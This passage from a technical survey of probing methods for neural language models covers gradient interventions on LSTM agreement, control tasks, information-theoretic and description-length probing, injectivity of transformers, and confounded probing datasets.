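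$$h' = h + \eta\,(z - p)\,w$$

The state moves along the probe's weight vector $w$, and it moves further when the probe gives the correct number a lower probability. With a plural subject and $\eta = 0.5$, the step is $0.05\,w$ if the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, and $0.4\,w$ if that probability is 0.2.

| Agreement accuracy, per cent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sentences | 78.1 | 85.4 |
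| Nonsense sentences | 70.7 | 75.6 |

The intervention changed little else. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each word of a text, did not change much. In "an official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the log-probability of "2003" moved only from −3.95 to −3.97. Before the intervention, the LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher log-probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75). Afterward, "suggest" fell to −6.44 and "suggests" rose to −5.69.

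The effect also lasted. Probes on later states became more accurate too, even for the gates, which the intervention had not changed directly.

The seven-point gain on natural sentences in the English test is a net gain of only three correct answers, from 32 to 35 out of 41. The nonsense set is better evidence, with a net gain of 18 out of 369, although its sentences are variants of the same 41.

The method also requires the correct number in advance, so it doesn't make the LSTM a better language model for new text. Alishahi and colleagues, who organised the workshop where the paper won best paper, wrote that the intervention improved language modelling results. The perplexity comparison doesn't support this, since only the choice of verb clearly improved.

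### Steering the output and finding the cause

The experiment still gives evidence that the LSTM uses the pattern the probes found, which no probe score can provide. If that pattern had been decodable but unused, changing it would not have changed the verb several words later. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes detect features the LSTM uses.

However, a direction that can steer the output need not be the one the network normally relies on. Let $m(h)$ be the network's preference for the plural verb at the end of the sentence, measured as a difference in log-probability. For a small step,

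$$m(h') - m(h) \approx \eta\,(z - p)\; w \cdot \nabla m(h)$$

The preference moves the right way whenever $w$ points even partly in the same direction as $\nabla m$. Suppose two units both correlate with the subject's number, but only one affects the verb. A probe may give both the same weight. The step then changes both units, but the output improves only because of one. The experiment would look like a success even though half of what the probe found had no effect on the verb.

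Giulianelli and colleagues did not report two tests that would have helped. One is a step of the same size in a random direction, and the other is a step towards the wrong number, which should make agreement worse.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the cause without starting from a probe. They set each of the same LSTM's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, while it processed simple constructed sentences. Only two units, both in the second layer, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance on the harder sentences with an attractor. Removing unit 776 reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, from 92 to 48 per cent on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy". Removing unit 988 did so only when the subject was singular, and accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars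 greets the guy" fell from 87 to 54 per cent.

On easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", no single unit mattered. The network also stores number in a group of other units, but these switch to the number of each new noun. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model on the network's state at the subject, leaving out units 776 and 988. Once the network had read an attractor, the model's predictions were almost perfectly reversed.

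This could explain why Giulianelli and colleagues' probes for the subject position worked poorly later in the sentence. At the subject, a probe can rely on the units that track the latest noun, but these mislead it after an attractor. But the two studies differ on where errors come from. Lakretz and colleagues observed informally that units 776 and 988 almost always hold the correct number, even when the network chooses the wrong verb. They suspected interference from the other units, not a fault in storing the subject's number.

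They also found how the two units preserve the number. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb, and its activity drops right afterwards. Its connections to units 776 and 988 are exceptionally strong. While it is active, it pushes their forget gates open, which preserves the old content, and their input gates closed, which blocks new nouns. A probe on the whole state cannot show nearly this much detail. The finding was possible partly because the number is stored in just two units, as removing units one at a time would not reveal a distributed representation.

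### The same technique in transformers

Later studies applied the gradient step to transformers, usually with many steps instead of one. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences with two valid structures, such as "the woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if she saw both of them falling, and "was" if "the dog" begins a separate statement. They changed BERT's vectors until a probe for sentence structure predicted one structure or the other. This method doesn't require a correct answer, and it tests changes toward both structures.

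Tucker and colleagues found evidence that the standard BERT uses sentence structure to predict a missing word. A version trained to answer questions did not appear to use it. Probes recovered sentence structure from its vectors, but using a probe to change the structure did not change the answers as expected.

The best-known later use is in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), where Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The network never received the board or the rules, but after training on 20 million random games, only 0.01 per cent of its top predictions were illegal moves. Linear probes for the state of each square were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. MLP probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on a network with random weights.

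Li and colleagues then used the MLP probe's gradient to change a single square, for example from white to black, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They had to repeat the change in every layer from a chosen one upwards, because later layers also use information from before the change. This let them control the network's predictions, and they concluded that the network has a non-linear representation of the board.

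The steering result has held up better than the conclusion that the board representation is nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the board is linearly decodable if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The player changes with each move, so whether a disc is black depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, a combination that a linear probe cannot easily compute. Adding vectors to the state was then enough to control the moves. The earlier steering had worked even though it used an MLP, which was more complicated than the representation required.

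In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well such methods change one property without affecting others. They changed the subject's number in BERT's vectors for Linzen and colleagues' sentences, then checked the result with separate probes. The score $C$ is the average probability that these probes assigned to the intended number. The score $S$ measures how little the intervention affected the number of another noun before the verb, where 1 means no change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either score is low.

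In BERT's last layer, the best gradient method had a $C$ of 0.89 but an $S$ of only 0.40, for a reliability of 0.55. A method that moves the vector across the boundaries of linear classifiers had a reliability of 0.83. In layers 1 to 9 of 12, the gradient methods were the most reliable. When $S$ is low, a change in the output may come from damage to other information.

Results from 2026 are also unfavourable to the gradient methods in the last layer. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama-3-8B, where two versions of the method had a reliability of 0.42 and 0.47. They argued that a probe's boundary may not match the way the model uses a property. Their alternative uses no probe and follows the gradient of the model's preference for one verb form over the other. It reached a reliability of 0.87, though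 a probe's gradient did better on some other grammatical tests.

In the last layer, this alternative adds a multiple of $u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}$ to the state, where $u$ is the vector the model uses to compute a word's score. This makes "are" more likely relative to "is", whatever the state encodes about the subject. It is a good way to change the verb, but the change isn't evidence that the model relies on the subject's number. Moving the state along a probe's gradient can at least fail to change the output, as it did in Tucker and colleagues' question-answering model.

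## Whether the score belongs to the representation or to the classifier, 2019 onwards

A probe's accuracy depends on what it learns from its labels as well as on the representation, but most of the early studies treated high accuracy as a fact about the representation. Suppose a network's vectors recorded only which word stands at each position. With enough labelled examples, a probe could learn that "the" is a determiner and "cabinet" a noun. It would then tag most words correctly, even though the network had never grouped words by part of speech.

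In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how to tell whether a probe's score reflects the representation or the probe itself. They pointed out that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

### A task that a probe can only memorise

Their answer was the control task, which has random labels that stay fixed for each word. For part-of-speech tagging, they built it as follows:

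1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
3. Give the word this tag wherever it occurs, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the new labels, and test it on other sentences.

For example, the labels for "run" and "walk" might be:

| Word and context | Real tag | Control tag |
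|---|---|---|
| "run" in "they run home" | verb | adverb |
| "run" in "the run ended" | noun | adverb |
| "walk" in "they walk home" | verb | determiner |
| "walk" in "the walk ended" | noun | determiner |

If the network places verbs close together, the probe can learn a single region for all of them, which helps it predict the real tags but not the control tags, because the control tags of "run" and "walk" are unrelated. To predict control tags, the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and remember its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that were not in its training data.

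Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang used vectors from the first layer of ELMo and about 40,000 training sentences. Their standard MLP had one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Probe, per cent correct | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
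| MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the MLP predicted real tags almost equally well, but the MLP was far better at memorising arbitrary ones. The MLP's score on the real task is therefore weaker evidence of what ELMo's representations encode.

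Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not make the MLP more selective. Dropout discourages a classifier from learning patterns that hold only in the training examples. The control labels are the same in the test data, so memorising them is not this kind of overfitting.

Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units helped and barely lowered accuracy. It cut the probe from about 1.1 million weights to 11,000. The rank-10 linear probe has about as many weights and also passes everything through ten numbers, but it scored 17 points lower on the control task, so the non-linear step evidently makes memorising easier.

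Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, in which the probe finds the word that a given word depends on, such as the verb that a subject depends on. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules, which made the correct answer the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last. The MLP beat the simplest probe on the real task by 92.3 per cent to 89.0, but it scored 93.0 on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. They accepted that an MLP may still be the right choice, since a simpler probe may not be able to extract some information about sentence structure.

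### Two layers and two rankings

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, the results for part of speech were:

| Representation | Accuracy | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Several studies had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better than the second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes do well on the first layer because they can identify words more easily there, and knowing the word helps greatly in guessing its tag. A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network, but it gets less help from word identity.

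This explanation is plausible, but higher selectivity doesn't establish that the second layer is better. Its 5.4-point lead in selectivity comes entirely from a lower control score, since its accuracy on real tags is slightly lower than the first layer's. A layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognise. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

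Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as their materials.

### Consequences for the MLP probes of 2016 to 2018

The criticism applies most directly to MLP probes that tagged single words, such as those Belinkov and colleagues trained on translation encoders in 2017. Many of the words in the test data also occurred in training. Some of the reported differences between layers were only a few tenths of a point, and could have arisen because the probe recognised words more easily from some layers than from others. Their later study found a similar division between lower and higher layers with linear probes, which makes it less likely that the MLP created the pattern. But linear probes can also memorise words, as the 71 per cent on the control task shows.

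A year earlier, Bisazza and Tump had run a very similar test with random labels. They also kept the test words out of the training data, which is the more reliable remedy.

The criticism's implications for sentence embeddings are less clear. Belinkov noted that control tasks suit properties of words and are hard to extend to properties of sentences. Sentences rarely repeat, so a probe that memorized their random labels in training could not use them on the test set. Linear probes aren't always an option either, because they cannot solve Adi and colleagues' tests of word content and word order.

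### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew the opposite conclusion about which probe to use. They argued that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a representation $R$ and a property $T$, such as a word's tag:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the tag in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Nobody can compute the second quantity directly, because it depends on the true probabilities $p$ of the tags given the vector. A probe supplies its own probabilities $q$, and its average loss is

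$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the smallest loss gives the tightest one. On this view, there is no reason to prefer a simple probe, and no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property.

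Pimentel and colleagues then showed where this definition leads. Assume that an encoder never gives two different sentences the same vectors. One can then in principle recover the sentence $S$ from its vectors $R$. Since processing cannot add information in either direction,

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$$

and the two quantities must be equal. The vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. Nobody needs an experiment to find this out, and Pimentel and colleagues called the search for syntax in such vectors "nonsensical" under their own definition. The same reasoning applies to an untrained encoder, provided that it also keeps sentences distinct.

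They proposed measuring instead how much a vector that depends on context adds to one that doesn't. A control function $c$ replaces the contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word, and the gain is

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs and kept the best. Some of the results, in bits, were:

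| Task and language | Uncertainty at the start | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Gain as a share of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 4.4% |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 8.8% |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −4.2% |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 12.2% |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.2% |

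A dependency label names the relation between two words, such as subject or object. BERT improved on fastText in all eleven languages for these labels, but in only five for part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT's vectors encode little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

The percentages understate BERT's contribution because they measure its gain as a share of the starting uncertainty. Knowing the words themselves removes most of that uncertainty, so no encoder could have achieved a large gain on this measure. For English dependency labels, fastText leaves one bit of uncertainty, and BERT removes 55 per cent of it.

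The negative gains are more informative, because the true gain cannot by definition be negative, since the contextual vector also identifies the word. A negative estimate means that even the best of 50 MLPs failed to find information in BERT's vectors that another probe found in fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the limited training data. They called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but did not attempt one.

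### Learning the task and encoding the property

Pimentel and colleagues also objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language, most obviously in learning words. This objection misses part of Hewitt and Liang's concern, which was whether the network or the probe had done the memorising. A low control score is evidence that the probe did less of it.

Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP often tagged the word "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually tagged it correctly. They suspected that the MLP was combining two separate clues, the final "-s" and the word's use in a name, to make a distinction that ELMo might not. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so it would mislead researchers less often.

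Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between learning and encoding. They rearranged the formula for the probe's loss:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

A probe's loss can be low because the representation contains much information about the property, or because the probe has come close to the true probabilities. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two cases.

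The formula has a further consequence when combined with Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem. If two encoders both keep all sentences distinct, $I(T;R)$ is the same for both. Any difference in loss must then come from the last term:

$$H_q(T \mid R_1) - H_q(T \mid R_2) = \mathrm{KL}_1 - \mathrm{KL}_2$$

Comparing two such encoders measures only how close the probe came to the ideal on each. The mutual-information view treats the probe's limitations as error, but the differences that researchers wanted to study come only from those limitations.

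Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are almost equivalent as ways of choosing a probe, and Belinkov repeated this result in a review. The evidence for it is weaker than for their formula. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They considered this good agreement because accuracy and loss correlated no better for the same control. They also assumed in their derivation that the random labels are independent of the representation, but no probe could score 93 per cent on a control task if that were true.

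### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a way to count the probe's effort as part of its score. Suppose that Alice has the vectors and their labels, and Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, which gives label $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the vector $x_i$, the cost is

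$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A label takes one bit to send if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.015 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 0.99. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

Voita and Titov measured this total, the description length, in two ways. The online code never sends the probe itself:

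1. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without any model. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits, which is about 5.5 bits for 45 tags.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on these labels, from the same random starting weights.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next portion, which brings the total to 0.2 per cent.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger portions until Bob has all the labels.

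If the portions end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, where $t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels, the total is

$$t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

A probe that learns the task from few examples gives a short code because it soon predicts the later portions well. Zhang and Bowman had revealed the same differences by training the probe on less data.

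The variational code does send the probe. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights, and training produces a distribution $\beta$ over the weights that fit the labels. The length is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[C(\theta)\big]$$

Here $C(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the labels using a probe with weights $\theta$, calculated as before, and $\mathbb{E}_{\beta}$ averages it over $\beta$. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights. A weight that doesn't need to be precise takes few bits, and training removes hidden units whose weights take more bits than they save on the labels.

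Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's experiment with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors before any context has been added. In each cell, the real tags come first and the control tags second:

| Real tags / control tags | Accuracy, per cent | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
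| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Sending the real tags without any model would take about 5.2 million bits, 60 times as many as the variational code for layer 1.

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones. This makes sense, because a word fully determines its random label, while its real tag may depend on the context. Code length still distinguished the two tasks, since the random labels took over 60 per cent more bits. The probe for the random labels was also larger after pruning, with 214 and 137 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 33 and 49 in the probe for the real tags.

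Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe sizes. The random labels gave higher accuracy than the real ones at eight of them, but never a shorter code. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed and less accurate with another, but its code was shorter every time. Layer 1 therefore does better on description length, as it usually does on accuracy, whereas layer 2 does better on selectivity.

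Some of the advantage of code length over accuracy comes only from how the results are presented. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. On part of speech, layer 1 accuracy was 97.8 per cent for the trained network and 95.7 for the random one, while the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The random network's error rate is almost twice the trained network's, a larger ratio than that of the code lengths, although the accuracies look close. The variational and online codes also don't always rank the networks in the same order. For deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, layer 2 of the trained network had a longer variational code than the random network (56.8 kilobits against 54.3) but a shorter online code (55 against 65).

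### A score for a stated class of probes

Later in 2020, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, conceded in *Pareto Probing* that accuracy alone is not enough, because choosing the most accurate probe tells us about the sentence, not the representation. They also showed that choosing the simplest probe fails, using the example of one-hot vectors, which have one coordinate per word and mark only which word it is. If one allows only very simple probes, one-hot vectors appear to encode more about parts of speech than BERT does, because the probe has no capacity to use anything but the word's identity.

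"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" (2020) recommends training many probes and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. The useful probes are those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The paper uses several measures of complexity, including how well a probe can fit its training data when the labels are shuffled.

The choice of task mattered as much as the choice of probe. On part-of-speech tagging, choosing each word's most frequent tag was already right 86 per cent of the time in English, and fastText did better than BERT at every level of probe complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. When the probe had to predict the full structure of a sentence, BERT did clearly better in four of the five languages, and fastText did slightly better in Marathi.

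*Pareto Probing* also identified a weakness of description length. The length of the variational code depends on the agreed distribution over weights, which one can choose to favour one kind of probe. The online code avoids this choice but still depends on the type of probe and how one trains it.

The opposing sides therefore agree that a probe score is meaningful only relative to a stated class of probes. Hewitt and Liang compare two tasks within one class, and Voita and Titov include the complexity of the probe in the score. Pimentel and colleagues proved that if any function can serve as a probe, the result is the same for every encoder that keeps sentences distinct.

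Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a class of predictors. Mutual information between large vectors and labels is hard to estimate, but they proved a limit on the error of their estimate of usable information. The limit shrinks with more examples and grows with a more complex class. A simple probe may miss information, but researchers can get a much more reliable measurement of what it can use.

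*Conditional probing* (2021) used this definition to repair the comparison with a baseline. Let $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ be the information that probes of class $\mathcal{V}$ can use, and let $B$ be a baseline such as a context-free word vector. Subtracting one probe's score from another's estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to T)$$

If a representation adds a lot about the context but makes the word itself hard to recognise, subtracting the baseline's score from its score may give zero or less. Conditional probing gives both probes the baseline vector, along with the representation for one and zeros for the other. The difference between their scores estimates $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B)$, the usable information that the representation adds to the baseline. This suits representations like ELMo's second layer, where word identity is harder to extract.

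### Distinct inputs and distinct states

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that an encoder gives different sentences different representations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for transformers that read from left to right, the design of most current language models. With probability one, two different prompts produce different states at the last position, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps.

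The proof looks at two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and the squared distance between their last states, as a function of all the weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

A transformer combines smooth operations such as products and exponentials, so $h$ is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve in a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues constructed weights for which the two states differ, so $h$ is not zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random therefore have probability zero of falling on the set where it is zero. They also showed that gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set without volume.

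Computers round numbers, so the proven result may not hold in a running model. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. They also wrote a program that recovers a prompt exactly from its states. The state at each position depends only on the words up to that point, so the program tries candidates for the first word until the state matches, then moves on to the second. It reconstructed all 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking about 28 seconds each. The program needs the states at every position, and they left recovery from the last state alone to future work.

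Nikolaou and colleagues concluded that when a probe fails on such a model, missing information isn't the cause. This contradicts Adi and colleagues' premise about failed probes, but not their qualification "not encoded in a useful way". The theorem doesn't cover every encoder. For example, averaging word vectors does discard their order.

Distinct states can also be very close. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the states of two prompts was 0.001, compared with 0.620 in the last layer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only for the inputs they can receive. An arbitrary input that produces nearly the same output may not resemble the original.

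### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that the same problem affects methods that change a network's states, if those methods are flexible enough. Such methods might seem to avoid it because a probe that merely learned the task should have no effect on the network. Sutter and colleagues studied causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher trains an invertible map that converts the network's state into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then copies these coordinates from one input's run into another's, converts the state back and lets the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

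Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task if the map can be any invertible function. One assumption is that different inputs lead to different states, which Nikolaou and colleagues established for language models.

Experiments extended the result beyond the theorem, even to networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues asked models to name the recipient in sentences where two people appear and one gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, language models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly as the model improved at the task.

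This difference seems to favour linear maps. Sutter and colleagues shared that intuition but said they could not justify it formally, and noted that researchers had never settled the same question for probes. They recommended using a linear map when there is reason to believe the network encodes the variable linearly, and otherwise balancing accuracy against complexity.

They also found that the learned map failed when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in the training sentences. This check doesn't depend on choosing the right class of maps. Bisazza and Tump's precaution of separating the words in the training and test data therefore exposes memorisation here too.

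## Confounded test sets and unstable rankings of encoders, 2019 to 2023

Early probing studies assumed that a dataset tests the property it is named after, so that a probe can do well on a part-of-speech dataset only if the vectors encode parts of speech. They also assumed that the probe's setup does not affect how encoders rank. Between 2019 and 2023, four papers found problems with these assumptions.

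### Neighbouring words in a single vector

*Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) showed that a word's vector contains a good deal of information about the words around it. Many probes on language models read only one word's vector. The finding weakens the usual argument that such a probe cannot work out the syntax itself because it never sees the other words.

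Zhang and Bowman's test for neighbouring words was run on ELMo and BERT. The probe, an MLP with 64 hidden units, receives one word's vector and predicts which of 8,282 words stands a fixed number of places away. It was trained on 43,124 examples.

| Per cent correct | BERT, best layer | ELMo, first layer | ELMo, before context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 84.8 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Next word | 62.3 | 43.7 | 12.1 |
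| Previous word | 51.2 | 43.9 | 11.3 |
| Two places away | 24.2 | 21.5 | 7.6 |
| Three places away | 14.7 | 12.8 | 5.6 |

The last column shows how often a probe correctly predicts a word's neighbours from that word alone. Kunz and Kuhlmann considered these scores a conservative estimate because a probe that misses the exact neighbour may still recover a similar word, which is often just as useful.

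They then proposed the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. In "the run ended", for example, a probe can learn that "run" is a noun if its vector contains traces of the preceding "the", even if the encoder does not represent part of speech. They argued that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should first rule this out, and that the usual baselines cannot do so. A control task measures only how well the probe memorises the word itself. Context-free vectors contain no information about neighbours, so beating them may only show that this information helps. An untrained LSTM does preserve it, but perhaps in a less useful form.

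Zhang and Bowman's results count against the strict form of the hypothesis, because their untrained LSTMs preserved neighbouring words better than the trained ones but led to less accurate part-of-speech tagging. The hypothesis could still hold if trained networks store the neighbours in a more useful form, for instance by grouping words that behave alike, but such grouping is already a large part of representing parts of speech.

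The hypothesis explains differences between layers more convincingly. Adjacent words were easiest to identify from BERT's vectors in layers 2 and 3, and words two places away were easiest to identify in layer 6. Part of speech depends mostly on the word and its immediate neighbours, while syntax depends on a wider context. Probes could therefore do best on part of speech in lower layers, and on syntax in middle layers, only because of which words they can recover from those layers.

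Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested whether it helps to restrict the probe by giving it fewer training examples. With up to 1,024 examples, probes predicted dependency labels better from BERT's context-free input layer than from layer 6. If BERT already encoded how words relate, its lead over context-free vectors should instead have been largest with few examples. A brief look at the errors suggested that probes on the input layer learned easy relations faster, such as the one between "the" and its noun, because the words themselves were easier to recognise.

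### Test items the probe has already seen

In edge probing, a common format for such tests, the probe receives the vectors of one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For example, it may label "Barack Obama" as a person, or predict whether "Barack Obama" and "he" refer to the same person. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 of these datasets covering ten tasks and found that almost all repeated many training items in the test data. If "Google" is always labelled an organisation in the training data, the probe can label it correctly in the test data just by recognising the name.

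A probe could solve from 3 to 98 per cent of a dataset's test items by memorising them, and more than half in eight of the 17 datasets. The shares were highest for part of speech, at 90 to 98 per cent.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained probes on BERT and RoBERTa and on the same networks with random weights, then removed the memorisable items from the test data. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random networks lost a larger part of their score than the trained ones, and in eight of these the loss was more than twice as large. They reported each loss as a share $r$ of the original accuracy, so the original accuracy is the filtered accuracy divided by $1 - r$. For MLP probes, this gives:

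| Per cent correct | BERT, all items | BERT, filtered | Random BERT, all items | Random BERT, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, web text | 94.9 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 31.5 |
| Names, CoNLL 2003 | 96.9 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 57.3 |
| Dependency label, web text | 86.4 | 80.6 | 58.1 | 42.4 |
| Whether a dependency exists, Penn Treebank | 90.1 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 80.1 |

BERT's lead on part of speech, already clear at 21 points, grew to 48 points, so the repeated items had hidden much of its advantage.

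The filter may also exaggerate the gap. Ray Choudhury and Kalra described memorisable items as those that occur in the training data with only one label. But a table of each word's most frequent tag is right for only about 90 per cent of English words, so 98 per cent seems too high for this definition. The figure probably includes every test word that had the same tag somewhere in the training data, even if it also had others. The filtered set would then contain only new words and known words with a tag they never had in training. A memorised tag is always wrong for these known words, and the set as a whole puts a random network at a disadvantage by design. The filter also does not control for neighbouring words, which BERT may use to identify the part of speech of a new word.

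Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that a simple probe on filtered data can make description length unnecessary. They also argued on theoretical grounds that with many examples the code length does not depend on the vectors, because the code length for a probe with $p$ weights and $n$ examples is about $\frac{p}{2}\log n$. But this formula covers only the probe, and the code length for the labels, given the probe, still depends on the vectors.

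### The advantage of larger vectors

Sentence embeddings vary widely in size. The Universal Sentence Encoder produces 512 numbers per sentence, InferSent 4,096 and skip-thought 4,800. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) argued that these differences make many comparisons unfair. They averaged word2vec vectors of increasing size and found that the mean score on six downstream tasks rose with size, quickly at first and then more slowly. At equal size, the Universal Sentence Encoder had little or no advantage over these averages.

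The size of sentence vectors also affects probing scores. Wieting and Kiela's random projection raised the score on word content by almost ten points. When they tried 24,576 dimensions on downstream tasks, their random echo state network classified 92.2 per cent of questions correctly, up from 87.9, and overtook InferSent, which scored 90.6 when projected to the same size. On some other tasks, the largest vectors seemed to cause overfitting.

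A result from Cover's 1965 paper helps to explain why the effect of size depends on the amount of training data. Suppose that $N$ points in $d$ dimensions have no special arrangement and each gets one of two labels at random. A linear probe can separate the two classes perfectly half of the time when

$$N = 2(d+1)$$

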